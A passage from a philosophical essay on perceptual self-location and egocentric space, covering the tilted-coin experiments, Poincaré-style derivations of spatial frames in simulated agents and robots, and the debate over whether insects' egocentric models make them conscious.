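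Mitchell proposes completing it with *h*, an element of the experience that works like the word "here" but doesn't require the golfer to have the concept. *h* refers to the area centred on the perceiver, without representing that area as the perceiver's own location. Because *h* picks out one definite place, it explains as well as "me" would why the golfer ducks. It also requires less of her, or of a cat that sees a mouse run towards it. In the drum, on this account, the surroundings first appear to spin relative to *h*, and then *h* appears to spin relative to the surroundings.

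One problem with this view is that places do not spin. Schwenkler had already rejected "here is moving" as nonsense, because when we move, "here" comes to refer to a different place. Mitchell replies that an illusion can present a place as doing something that no place can do. This reply covers the illusion in the drum, but not an ordinary walk, where the experience of moving is accurate. In such cases, Mitchell says, the experience attributes the movement to whoever occupies the place, while representing it only as "here". But if "here" travels with its occupant, it is hard to distinguish from a minimal representation of the self.

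Schellenberg's *de hinc* content, or content "from here", is a middle position of the same kind. In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) apply the notion to insects and contrast it with *de se* representation. *De hinc* content includes the location that Perry leaves in the background, but doesn't identify it as *mine*.

Schellenberg (2007) asks how we can perceive the intrinsic spatial properties of things, such as their shape, when we always see them from a particular place. She argues that this takes a practical understanding of space, which requires us to represent our location in relation to the things we see. On her account, we represent that location as the place from which we perceive objects and would act on them. Like Schwenkler's view, this is a self-location thesis, but it gives action a role that his does not.

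### One agent with several frames

It is not always obvious where "here" is or which way it faces. Suppose a woman has turned her head 30 degrees to the right of her trunk. A lamp 15 degrees to the right of where her trunk is pointing is then 15 degrees to the left of where she is facing, yet it doesn't seem to her to be in two directions at once.

Adrian Alsmith discusses a case like this in *The structure of egocentric space* and finds the same complication in hearing. He cites an experiment by Neelon, Brungart and Simpson in which listeners indicated lines that pointed straight at themselves from various directions. When extended, the lines crossed towards the front of the head for sounds within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, and further back, roughly midway between the ears, for sounds more than about 60 degrees to the side.

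We could try to restore unity by converting everything into one master frame, fixed to either the head or the trunk. The head contains the eyes, ears and organs of balance, but the trunk is larger and steadier. Alsmith doubts that we need to choose, because people seem to use whichever frame suits the task. He instead proposes an *agentive* account, building on Bill Brewer and others who developed Evans's link between perception and action. On this account, the single acting body that Split lacked unites the frames. The woman turns her head left to face the lamp and veers right to walk to it, and the two directions don't conflict because the same agent uses both.

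If this is right, perception can locate perceivers through what it prepares them to do, and they need not appear as items in the scene. This fits *de hinc* content well and is arguably compatible with the Minimal View. Alsmith leaves open whether a perspectival experience must represent the perceiver as "me".

### The tilted coin

Some philosophers doubt that perspective has any effect on how shapes look. A round coin seen at an angle projects an ellipse onto the retina, and philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about whether it also *looks* elliptical in any sense. Eric Schwitzgebel writes that such a coin looks "not elliptical at all" to him.

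Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone tested this question experimentally in 2020. Morales and Firestone describe the study in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*. Participants saw two coins and had to find the one that was really an ellipse, which always faced them head-on. The other coin was usually a circle, which either faced them too or stood at an angle, so that it projected an ellipse. Participants took longer when the circle was at an angle, much as people take longer to find a red square among red triangles than among blue ones. Tilting the circle should not have slowed them if a tilted circle looks nothing like an ellipse. The slowdown appeared in all nine of the original experiments, some of which used squares and trapezoids, and in a tenth experiment the following year.

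In several experiments, participants had ample opportunity to see the true shapes. In one, they had to look at the coins for a full second before responding. In two others, they sat in front of real wooden coins for nearly half an hour, after showing that they could name every shape correctly without time pressure. In one of these two, they made errors on only 1.6% of trials when the circle faced them and 2.8% when it was tilted. The original paper, as quoted in Nautilus' *This Vision Experiment Resolved a Centuries-Old Philosophical Debate*, concluded that objects have an objective shape "out there" and a perspectival shape "from here".

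In 2022 Johannes Burge and Tyler Burge argued that the experiments support no claim about perspective or the perception of shape. They noted that participants became less accurate as well as slower when the circle was tilted. Morales and Firestone replied that this would have been a problem only if participants had been slower but more accurate, since they might then just have been taking more care. Burge and Burge also objected that tilting a coin exposes its rim and changes its shading as well as its outline. But a visible rim should make the circle easier to rule out, so it can't explain why the search became harder.

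Morales and Firestone take more seriously the objection that a tilted coin's true shape may be harder to work out, because people have to rely on weaker cues such as shading, and that this alone might slow them down. They answer with the experiments that allowed long viewing, and with their tenth experiment, which used real coins at the distance where two-eyed depth perception is best for judging shape. I find this answer persuasive but not conclusive, because participants still had to respond quickly on each trial. Someone who has known for half an hour which coin is round may still need a moment longer to confirm it when the coin is tilted. Morales and Firestone also accept that their results don't fully decide the matter.

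Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Burge and Burge thought their opponents were adding a new entity to the science of vision, located somewhere between the coin and its image on the retina. Morales and Firestone deny this and point out that Burge and Burge also accept that we are commonly aware of an elliptical shape when we look at a tilted plate. Cheng, Lin and Wu, in *Perspectival Shapes Are Viewpoint-Dependent Relational Properties*, agree that the two sides mean the same property, one the coin has relative to a viewpoint.

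Cheng and his co-authors also distinguish the questions of whether the coin looks elliptical, whether the visual system represents an ellipse, and whether it does so consciously. Slower search most directly supports the claim that the visual system represents an ellipse. Henke and Weksler, in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, describe perspectivalism as a view about what visual experience presents. Slower search is weaker evidence for that view, because an ellipse that the visual system represents unconsciously could also distract people.

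The coin experiments provide less evidence about self-location. The elliptical profile is a relation between the coin and a place, and a camera there would record the same ellipse. If vision retains the profile, it retains effects of viewpoint, but the viewpoint itself may still be an unarticulated constituent.

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about the elliptical look of a tilted coin. Some think that vision represents the ellipse as a property of the coin, while others think that it comes from how vision represents the coin's real shape. Morales and Firestone suggest testing this with very brief displays, in which people sometimes see the colour of one object on another. If people can also see a tilted coin's ellipticity on a neighbouring object, vision probably represents ellipticity as a feature in its own right.

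### A forward-facing camera

A robot might have a camera fixed to its front and a trained network that turns the images into steering commands. The images change whenever the robot moves. The network might *represent* the viewpoint by keeping and using an internal estimate of where the camera is and which way it points. It might *discount* the viewpoint, so that a round table has the same internal description from every side. It might also do neither. A robot that has learned to follow a yellow line could steer towards whichever side of the image has more yellow, without needing to estimate its own position or the line's shape. The camera's place on the robot would be like Z-land, something the network relies on but never has to represent because it never changes.

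A network can also represent the viewpoint in order to discount it. According to Klein and Barron, insects do something similar when they turn, using a copy of the motor command to cancel the turn's effect on what they see. But a network might recognise the table from different viewpoints without estimating the viewpoint, for instance by using the table's colour.

We could try to distinguish the three possibilities by moving the camera around a fixed object, and then by altering the network's internal activity directly:

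| The network | When the camera moves around a fixed object | When we alter activity that correlates with viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the viewpoint | Some activity follows the camera's position, whatever the object is | The robot acts as if its camera had moved |
| Discounts the viewpoint | The activity that describes the object stays the same | The robot misjudges the object's shape or position, if it was using an estimate of the viewpoint to correct for them |
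| Does neither | Activity changes with the image, and no part of it follows only the camera or only the object | Steering may change, but not as it would if the camera had moved |

Each test needs a control. Decoding the camera's position from the network with a probe is weak evidence, because the images already contain this information and even an untrained network may preserve it. The evidence would be stronger if a simple probe succeeded on the trained network in unfamiliar rooms but failed on the raw images and on an untrained copy. Activity that stays the same from every angle is also ambiguous, since it would do so in a network that does not respond to the table at all. We would have to check that the activity changes when we replace the round table with an oval one.

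The striped drum can also be used to test a robot whose network has a memory. We let the robot see a charging station straight ahead, then lower the drum around the robot and rotate it a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The robot stays still, but its images are the same as if it had made a quarter-turn clockwise. We leave the drum in place, so that the charger stays hidden, and see which way the robot sets off to reach it. If the network has registered the motion as a turn by the robot, the robot will head left, where the charger would be after such a turn. If the network has attributed the motion to the drum, or ignored it, the robot will go straight on.

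Even a robot that headed left would not settle the dispute between Schwenkler and Mitchell, because "I have turned" and "here has turned" would require the same correction. The camera is also fixed to the robot, so the robot sees and acts from practically the same place. An experimenter could separate the two places by moving the camera to the wall and rolling a ball sometimes towards the camera and sometimes towards the robot. If the network learned to move the robot aside only when the ball was heading for the robot, we could no longer explain its behaviour by the ball's approach towards the point of view.

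## Deriving a spatial frame from movement and sensation

Engineers helped determine the spatial frame of every machine discussed so far. They mounted the camera on the front of the robot, or gave the navigation agent its goal as a position relative to itself. The frame can seem like an arbitrary convention because the engineers could have put the origin somewhere else.

Several researchers have asked whether a controller could derive a spatial frame tied to its own body using only the way its inputs change as it varies its outputs. Such a controller might have a few hundred input wires and a few hundred output wires, all unlabeled. It would have no information about which wires come from an eye, which ones drive a neck, or whether there is any space around it. The researchers take their main idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

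### Changes that movement can cancel

The image on the retina changes when a white cup slides to the left, and also when someone paints the cup red. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré asked how we learn to treat the first as a change of position and the second as a change of state, when both reach us only as altered sensations. He answered that we can cancel the first by moving. If we turn our eyes to follow the cup, we get the original sensations back, but no movement will make a red cup look white again. He concluded that a motionless being could never have acquired the concept of space.

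The same idea explains how we can recognise one displacement in two different objects. A red ball and a green ball that each roll a metre to the right produce quite different sensations, both before and after they move. According to Poincaré, we count the two changes as the same displacement only because the same movement of our body corrects both. One correction followed by another is also a correction, and together they form what mathematicians call a *group*. For Poincaré, geometry is the study of the laws of this group. Only bodily movements that carry the sense organs along as a block belong to it, so clenching a fist does not, because it corrects no displacement.

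In *The Relativity of Space*, Poincaré added that we use our own body as the system of axes. If we see one object and a moment later hear another, we judge that they are in the same place when the same extension of the arm would reach both. More distant points correspond to longer series of movements from some initial position of the body.

### Counting dimensions

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this argument into a procedure by which a simulated organism with arbitrary wiring can find the number of dimensions of its space. Let M stand for the motor commands, E for the state of the environment and S for the sensory inputs, so that S = φ(M, E) for some unknown function φ. A small change in the inputs then has two parts:

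dS = (∂φ/∂M) dM + (∂φ/∂E) dE

The first part comes from the body and the second from the environment. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold the motor commands still while the environment changes, and discard any input that stays constant. Such inputs report only on the body, as the feeling of a bent elbow does.
2. Keep the environment still, make many small random movements, and count the independent ways in which the remaining inputs vary. Call this number m.
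3. Hold the motor commands still again, let the environment vary, and count in the same way. Call this number e.
4. Let both vary together, and call the result b.

If the body and the environment always caused different kinds of sensory change, b would equal m + e. When b is smaller, the shortfall is the number of independent changes that either of them can produce. Those are Poincaré's compensable changes, because a change that both can produce is one that the body can cancel. Their number d is therefore

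d = m + e − b

For example, an eye might slide along a rail and widen or narrow its pupil, while two lamps slide independently along a parallel rail. The eye's input depends on its offset from each lamp along the rail and on how much light the pupil lets in. The eye can change this input in two ways, by sliding and by adjusting its pupil, so m = 2. The lamps can also change it in two ways, so e = 2. Together they produce only three independent changes, because only the two offsets and the brightness can vary, so b = 3. This gives d = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The one shared change is both lamps sliding the same distance, which has the same effect as the eye sliding that distance the other way. The controller has found the single dimension of its world without measuring position.

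Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, applied the idea to a virtual rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. They scrambled its 90 sensory signals into 300 inputs and similarly scrambled 300 motor outputs to drive its sixteen movement parameters. The algorithm found fourteen independent effects of the body rather than sixteen, because each eye's pupil and eyelids both control only the amount of light. It found 27 effects of the environment, nine light sources moving in three dimensions, and 35 for the body and environment together. The result, 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, matches the three directions in which a rigid body can shift and the three ways in which it can turn. The algorithm also worked out motor commands that moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had made the head, eyes and eyelids move without coordination.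 It could not yet separate shifts from turns, so each of its six movements was an arbitrary mixture of the two.

The number of dimensions depends on the agent's body as well as the room. In *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018), the simulated head can rotate but not travel, so the correct count is 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, even though the simulated world also has three dimensions of position. The original linear method worked well for movements of a millionth of a degree but did progressively worse as movements got larger. A standard non-linear replacement never found the right value of m or b, so Laflaquière and colleagues changed how the agent explored.

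A more basic problem is that not every compensable change is spatial. Suppose we fit our two lamps with a shared dimmer. Then e rises to 3, but b stays at 3 because the pupil could already make everything darker, so d rises to 2. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, a set of notes on a reimplementation of the 2003 work, gives a similar example, in which half-closing the eyes compensates for a light that has doubled in brightness. The algebra of the corrections does not separate spatial changes from the others. Sliding and dimming combine in the same way as movements along two perpendicular rails, so the controller cannot distinguish this setup from movement on a plane.

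Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, accept this consequence. They describe an agent in a world of only sounds, which uses changes in pitch to build the same structure that other agents build from changes in position. They infer that our own notion of space might be a construct that does not require physical space. A more cautious conclusion is that the derivation identifies a pattern of compensation, and that the agent lacks the knowledge needed to call this pattern spatial.

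Step 2 also requires the environment to stay still, and the agent has no independent way to check that it does. The simulations keep it still by design. Real environments also bend and stretch, which Terekhov and O'Regan handle by having the agent record which positions of its sensor give matching readings before and after a change. In pilot simulations, changes that included a deformation produced less than 3% as many matches as rigid ones, so an agent could discard them by keeping only the changes with many matches.

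### Learning a layout by prediction

A spatial frame must specify which positions are adjacent and how far apart positions are, as well as the number of dimensions. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) recovered such a layout for a simulated arm with a retina. The layout combined a plane, corresponding to the retina's position, with a circle, corresponding to its orientation.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, credit this work with grounding the concept of "point of view" in the agent's motor space. The term refers only to a geometric viewpoint, the configuration of a sensor. They asked whether a network would develop this kind of spatial layout just by learning to predict what it will sense next.

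Their agent has a fixed base and a movable sensor. One part of the network, the encoder, converts a motor state (for an arm, its joint angles) into three numbers, called h. Another part predicts the next sensory input from the current sensory input and the h of both the current and next motor states. Training reduces only the prediction error, with no term for position or for a regular layout of h.

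Prediction could still favour one encoding. If two postures put the camera in the same place, they give the same image in every room, and a network that encodes them alike can use what it saw in one posture to predict what it will see in the other. Distances are harder to learn, because equal steps in space may need unequal changes in motor values. In the simpler of the two simulations, a sensor moves over a five-by-five patch of a grid, and the motor values that take it to the five columns are 0, 0.016, 0.125, 0.422 and 1. Suppose the sensor reads red in the first column and blue in the second. If the whole grid slides over by one column, the sensor will read red in the second and blue in the third. The same two readings now go with motor values 0.016 and 0.125 instead of 0 and 0.016, which is evidence that the two steps cover the same distance.

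If this reasoning is right, the agent should correctly represent which positions are neighbours when the environment stays still between one reading and the next, but correctly represent distances only when the environment also moves at other times. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compared three kinds of exploration, running each 50 times in the grid and 50 times in a more realistic simulation, where a three-jointed arm carried a small colour camera around a room full of random objects. One measure was large when the network gave distant codes to neighbouring sensor positions, and the other compared the distances between codes with the true distances between positions.

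| When the environment moves | Sensor on a grid | Arm in a room |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two readings of each pair | Poor prediction and an arbitrary layout | A rough layout |
| Never | Accurate prediction, with the right neighbours but the wrong distances | Similar, but the layout sometimes twists |
| Only after each pair of readings | Accurate prediction, with the right neighbours and distances | Right neighbours and distances, despite imperfect prediction |

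The rough layout in the top right cell came from the walls. When the arm is stretched out to the right, the far left of the room is never in view, so the average view varies with posture and by itself carries some information about position. The grid has no such edges, because a sensor that leaves one side reappears on the other. The layout for the static room twisted when two distant places looked alike and the network gave them similar codes.

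In the grid, the network predicted accurately both when the environment never moved and when it moved only after each pair of readings, but the network got the distances right only in the second case. Good prediction does not guarantee a good spatial frame, so an agent trained in one unchanging room could predict its camera images well and still have a distorted frame. The results were similar with 25 numbers in h instead of three and six motors instead of three, so they did not depend on a small h or a simple body.

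Because the theory constrains only relative distances, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz fitted the codes h to the true positions before comparing distances. The fit has the form Ah + c, where the matrix A can rotate, stretch or slant the whole layout and c can shift it. A network that turned every square into a slanted parallelogram would therefore get a perfect score, and the zero point of h could correspond to any position. The frame is egocentric because h depends only on the agent's posture. The same posture has the same code in every room, so the layout moves with the agent's base.

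### Motionless observers and moving robots

In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) test whether movement is necessary for deriving a spatial frame. They treat image models as an approximation to Poincaré's motionless being, because these models learn from pictures without controlling a camera. They examined whether the camera's movement between two views can be estimated from the difference between a model's internal descriptions of them. They scored the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

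A linear formula failed on the raw descriptions, with an R² of about −0.28 for DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million images. When Chen and colleagues added a small network to make the descriptions more linear, R² rose to about 0.65, averaged over three indoor scenes. The formula still failed on raw pixels with the same addition, so the model's training had contributed something. But across 707 scenes from the same collection, the best R² was above zero in only 31% and above 0.3 in only 3%.

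Chen and colleagues conclude that a motionless observer can discover space, up to a distortion that a simple adapter can remove. But they trained the adapter on recorded camera movements, information that Poincaré's being lacks. Their result shows that passive learning can produce descriptions from which an outsider can recover movement, but not that the model could separate changes of position from changes of state by itself. All the scenes were static, so they acknowledge that they did not test this distinction. Poincaré's claim about motionless beings now looks too strong if it means that their internal states can have no spatial structure, but it may still be right about what they could do with that structure.

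Other successors build in the agent's movement. In *Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025), a network that predicts its next input also receives a running estimate of its position, calculated from its own movements. This made its maps more accurate when different places looked alike, and it improved landmark navigation on a four-legged robot. The results are good evidence that self-movement helps organise a map, but the designers chose that role for it in advance. *Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026) generalises the older theory by defining when two histories leave an agent in the same perceptual state. They do so exactly when every policy the agent could follow from then on would give it the same probabilities of future observations. By this definition, identical robots one floor apart in the hotel, where the floors look the same, are in different states if the lift ride to the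 roof would take them different lengths of time.

### What an earned frame adds

In coordinate bookkeeping, the agent is one convenient origin among others. An agent that derives its frame from movement can only attach that frame to its own body, because its motor commands move its own sensors and nothing else. It cannot build a lamp-centred frame in the same way, since no command moves the lamp, and the lamp cannot derive a frame of its own because it cannot move. This partly answers the question of who set the origin, because nobody chose which body the frame is attached to, unlike in the arithmetic of the first section. The exact zero point is still arbitrary, though, in both Poincaré's account and the trained network.

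It is less clear that earning the frame matters. Suppose an engineer measures the arm and programs a second machine with a formula that gives the same h for every posture. The two machines now have the same frame and differ only in their histories. Anyone who thinks that a point of view depends on how a system currently works should treat them alike. The first machine could perhaps relearn its layout after someone bent the arm, but a calibration routine would give the second machine the same ability.

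Both machines use their frames only for prediction. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz moved their sensor at random and describe navigation as a later step to build on this foundation. Evans's condition that perception connect with behaviour is therefore only half met, because the frame is shaped by movement but does not yet guide it.

The formal derivations also leave out the role of danger in Poincaré's account. In *The Relativity of Space*, he defined a point by the blows that might come from it and the *parries* that would block them. Two objects occupy the same point if the same parry would protect us from either. His example was a headless frog, which wipes a drop of acid from its skin with the nearest foot, or with the other foot if the first has been cut off. Poincaré thought that natural selection had established such connections early because animals could not defend themselves without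 them. But the geometry would be the same if every blow were replaced with a harmless target, so danger explains why an animal has a spatial frame and why the frame matters to it, but not the frame's structure.

That is why Klein and Barron, who use Poincaré's argument to obtain a geometry with an origin, also attach value to things according to the animal's needs and past experience, and assume from the outset that certain kinds of brain activity are sufficient for consciousness. The equations in this section do not support that assumption, since they apply equally to the frog, the virtual rat and the agent that hears only pitches.

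Poincaré imagined a conscious creature fixed to a rock like a sea-polyp, able to reach out but not to travel. All its space would be relative to its body, yet it would think that space was absolute, because it would never have had another set of axes to compare with its own. We can notice that there is a choice of origin because we can use either our present position or an earlier one. The simulated arm has a fixed base, so its situation is much like the polyp's. Its frame has only one possible origin, which makes the frame more than a bookkeeping choice but would also keep a conscious creature in the arm's place from realising that it had a perspective.

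## Evidence from animal brains and whether it extends to robots

The simulated arm in the previous section uses its spatial frame only to predict its sensor readings. A foraging bee, by contrast, must find flowers, avoid predators and get home before it runs out of energy, while its own turns and the wind keep shifting everything it sees. Some researchers think that any brain able to do this has a subjective point of view as a result. This is the strongest argument for inferring experience from an egocentric model of the world, because it starts from human brains, where we know that experience occurs. It also raises the awkward question of whether robots have a point of view, since they have to navigate too.

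### Merker's account of the midbrain

*Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (Klein and Barron, 2016) builds on the work of the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who asked which parts of the human brain consciousness depends on. Damage to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can remove whole categories of experience, but no single part of it seems to be necessary for consciousness. Damage to the midbrain, a much older structure at the top of the brainstem, threatens consciousness itself. Many general anaesthetics also act mainly below the cortex, and activity resumes there as patients wake up. Klein, a philosopher, and Barron, a biologist, take this to mean that the midbrain and neighbouring structures support the capacity for experience, while the cortex supplies much of its content.

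Merker proposes that these structures select an animal's actions by combining what it senses with what it needs. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin, along with information about balance and eye position, and registers where things are around the animal. The hypothalamus monitors the state of the body. The basal ganglia and other structures set possible actions in competition for control of the muscles. A thirsty deer that sees a wolf beside the water, for example, has to use both its thirst and what it sees to decide what to do. On Merker's account, the brain produces a model of the animal in its surroundings, weighted by the animal's current needs. The competition between actions uses this model directly, so nothing inside the brain has to look at it.

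The model must also allow for the animal's own movement. When an animal turns its head, the image of a motionless tree sweeps across its eyes, much as the image of a moving tree would. Physiologists call the task of telling these cases apart the *reafference* problem. Merker argues that a mobile animal does better to solve it once, in a shared model, than separately in each sense, because balance, vision and touch carry different information about how the body is moving.

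### How an insect holds its course

Insects solve the same problem with far smaller brains, using the copy of the motor command mentioned earlier, which biologists call an *efference copy*. In an idealised case, a fly's brain sends a command to turn 30 degrees to the left, so the scenery should sweep 30 degrees to the right across its eyes. If the scenery sweeps 40 degrees instead, subtracting the expected 30 leaves 10 degrees that the command does not explain. The subtraction does not show whether a gust pushed the fly further round or the surroundings moved, as the striped drum did.

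The *central complex*, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain, corrects for self-motion to hold a heading. It uses visual landmarks, the polarisation of light from the sky, and signals from the body. In fruit flies, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) found a ring of nerve cells in which one patch is active at a time. The patch moves round the ring as the fly turns, and it keeps tracking the turns in the dark, although errors build up.

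To steer, the insect has to compare this heading with the direction of its goal. If it is facing 90 degrees, measured anticlockwise from east as before, and the goal lies at 130 degrees, it must turn 40 degrees to the left. The heading is relative to something outside the animal, so it is allocentric, but the resulting command to turn left is egocentric.

Another pair of structures, the *mushroom bodies*, helps insects learn what is worth approaching. Klein and Barron describe how cues associated with food attract a fruit fly only when it is hungry. What the insect has learned about an object then influences whether the central complex steers the insect towards it or away. The insect brain therefore connects places, needs and movements, as the midbrain does in Merker's account, though its anatomy is quite different.

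### From an egocentric model to experience

Barron and Klein presented their full argument in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They start from Merker's claim that the midbrain supports the capacity for subjective experience in vertebrates. They argue that it does so by producing an integrated, egocentric representation of the world, and that such a representation is sufficient for subjective experience. They conclude that insects have the capacity too, because the insect brain also produces such a representation. By "subjective experience" they mean that there is something it is like to be the animal, even if it cannot think about itself or report anything.

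Merker had left insects out in 2007, relying on a description of the insect brain as decentralised, with actions selected separately in each body segment. Klein and Barron consider this description outdated and say it was inspired by the engineer Rodney Brooks's walking robots. They point out that a small injury near a cockroach's central complex can abolish its voluntary movement, which would be surprising if control were that decentralised. They also reject the objection that insect brains are too small. A honeybee brain has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain, but they think only the organisation matters.

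Klein and Barron's criteria exclude some animals. Box jellyfish hunt with well-developed eyes, but different sense organs steer different parts of the body, and nothing brings the information together. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has a centralised nervous system but no spatial senses. When hungry, it moves about more, at random, whereas a hungry ant goes back to where it found food before. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm cannot represent where anything is, including itself. They say that no existing machine meets the criteria either, "as far as we know".

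The weakest step is the one from the midbrain to the egocentric model. Brain damage and anaesthesia can show that a person needs the midbrain to be conscious, but the midbrain does many things, and these findings do not identify modelling as the one that matters. The midbrain's role is also disputed. Mallatt and his co-author Todd Feinberg, who mostly support the case for insects, regard parts of Merker's theory as controversial and suggest that in mammals the cortex may have taken over functions that lower structures once performed. Other critics cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. Klein and Barron (2016) reply in *Insect consciousness* that such damage removes visual content but leaves the capacity for experience intact. They add that an animal that has lost its cortex is different from one that never had one. Both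 replies are reasonable defences against counterexamples, but neither adds evidence for the theory.

### The robot objection

Many critics of insect consciousness argue by comparing insects with robots. Jonathan Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, gives the general form of their argument: insects do many impressive things, but we could build a robot that did the same, and we would not think it was conscious. Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, applies this argument to Klein and Barron's definition of subjective experience. She considers the definition unusually liberal and argues that it could be used to show that some modern robots have subjective experiences.

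In *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, Cruse and Schilling (2016) discuss reaCog, a network that controls a six-legged walking robot. It selects actions, navigates and learns, and it uses an internal model of the whole body to plan ahead and find new solutions when it gets stuck. By Barron and Klein's standard, they say, reaCog should have subjective experience. They do not believe we can infer this, because nobody knows which neural activity produces experience or whether reaCog has that kind. They are willing to credit the network with some other functions that people associate with consciousness.

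Cruse and Schilling also argue that people can respond to a stimulus without experiencing it. In an experiment first performed in 1962, participants learned to press a button when a single square appeared on a screen, but not when two squares appeared, one on either side of its position. The experimenters then flashed the single square for about 30 milliseconds and followed it with the pair. Participants reported seeing only the pair, yet they pressed the button. This is good evidence against inferring experience from any one response, but weaker evidence against Barron and Klein, who claim that a whole integrated system has the capacity for experience, not that it is conscious of everything it reacts to. The participants had that capacity, since they were awake throughout and conscious of the two squares.

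Cruse and Schilling also object that ants and bees can find their way with fairly simple, separate mechanisms. One keeps track of the direction and distance to a food site, and another responds to what the insect sees nearby. If so, insects may have no integrated model of where they, the nest and the food are, and so may lack the feature that is supposed to make them conscious.

Klein and Barron do not answer this point directly in their reply. Their original article already described the modelling as "relatively lightweight" and said that an animal can construct a model as it goes, without storing a map. This makes it easier for both insects and robots to qualify. If an integrated model has to be something like a floor plan with the animal on it, a vacuum that maps the flat may have one while an ant does not. The ant does qualify if a running combination of senses, needs and self-motion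 is enough, but it is then hard to see why reaCog would not.

Klein and Barron's best answer is to tie the relevant function closely to specific biological problems and to how evolution solved them. This would exclude robots, but it needs further justification. A robot that has to avoid falling downstairs faces much the same problem as an animal, and it is unclear why the origin of the solution should affect whether the robot has experiences. Klein and Barron also say that no behavioural test will ever separate conscious animals from the rest, because we need to know how an animal does something as well as what it does.

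Barron and Clint Perry trained honeybees on a visual task in which a right choice brought a reward, a wrong one brought bitter quinine, and the bee could leave the trial instead of choosing. Bees left more often when the choice was hard, and did better overall as a result. Researchers have taken similar behaviour in vertebrates as a sign that an animal monitors its own uncertainty. But a bee would also behave like this if it simply left by default whenever the two options seemed equally attractive.

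### Perspective and feel

A machine might have a perspective without feeling anything. Rowlands (2016), in *Feel or perspective?*, objects that Klein and Barron use "subjective experience" and "consciousness" interchangeably, and warns that this could undermine their main argument. As his title indicates, the word "subjective" can conflate the idea that the world appears from a particular point of view with the idea that there is something it feels like to experience it. Hill (2016) likewise finds that Klein and Barron's article doesn't make clear what they mean by subjective experience.

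Klein and Barron reply that they are "cautiously committed" to a tight connection between experience and a first-person perspective. They take this from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who holds that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like *for* that organism. They have little interest in feel as a separate ingredient that could attach to almost anything. Nagel's definition explains why a conscious creature must have a perspective, but their argument needs the converse, that a creature with the right kind of perspective must be conscious. The definition does not establish this, because if an animal models the world from its own position, it does not obviously follow that there is something it is like for that animal. The navigation agent from the earlier sections may also model its surroundings from its own position.

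They expect advances in science to close the gap, as happened with the supposed gap between living and non-living matter. They also deny that the burden of proof is all theirs. They say it would be only if we already knew that consciousness was an advanced capacity, and they think it is ancient and widespread. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses insect consciousness as extravagant, but it does not give us a reason to believe that insects are conscious.

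According to Klein and Barron, Brian Key argues in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016) that a conscious nervous system must also contain "observer" networks that represent its own sensory processing. They reply that an observer in the brain would itself need explaining. If Key only means circuits that summarise sensory signals or feed back into them, insects have those. Many artificial networks have them too, so this version of the requirement would not exclude robots either.

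Merker (2016), who by then took insect sentience seriously, suggested looking for an insect equivalent of absence epilepsy. People having an absence seizure remain awake but briefly lose awareness. If an insect had similar episodes, losing its more flexible behaviour while still performing automatic actions, the contrast would be about as close to demonstrating sentience as outside observers are likely to get. Researchers have not yet agreed on whether insects are sentient. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review research on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep, and say that formal certainty is still not possible.

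### Phenomenal interface theory

In November 2025, Klein and Barron published a more abstract version of their view, *phenomenal interface theory*. It relies less on comparisons of anatomy and more on the problem a mobile animal must solve. Their example is a bee that needs nectar and pollen, must save energy and avoid danger, and gets its reward only when it returns to the hive. The value of each resource depends on the state of the bee and its colony.

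They describe this as a nonlinear multi-objective Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the cycle of states, actions and single-number rewards used in reinforcement learning. In a multi-objective one, the reward is a *vector*, a list of numbers with one entry for each need. "Nonlinear" means that a sum of the entries with fixed weights does not rank the options correctly.

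For example, suppose that a colony will fail unless it gets at least three units of nectar and three of pollen, and that its foragers can choose between three sites:

| Site | Nectar | Pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Clover | 10 | 0 |
| Poppies | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed meadow | 4 | 4 |

Only the meadow keeps the colony alive. But if we give nectar a weight of w and pollen a weight of 1 − w, the meadow always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights ranks the meadow first. The right ranking also changes as the stores fill up, since a colony with plenty of nectar should go to the poppies. Problems like this are hard, and computing an exact solution may be impractical.

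Klein and Barron divide the bee's task into working out what each available action is worth, choosing between the actions, and learning from the result. Their theory covers only the first part. They propose that a transformation, π, takes what the animal senses, the state of its body and what it has learned about value, and produces pairs of actions and value vectors:

π(senses, bodily state, learned values) = {(a₁, Q₁), (a₂, Q₂), …}

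For example, a₁ might be "fly to the clover", and Q₁ the nectar, pollen, energy use and danger the bee can expect if it does. This π only prepares the options for a choice, so it is not a policy, which reinforcement learning also writes as π.

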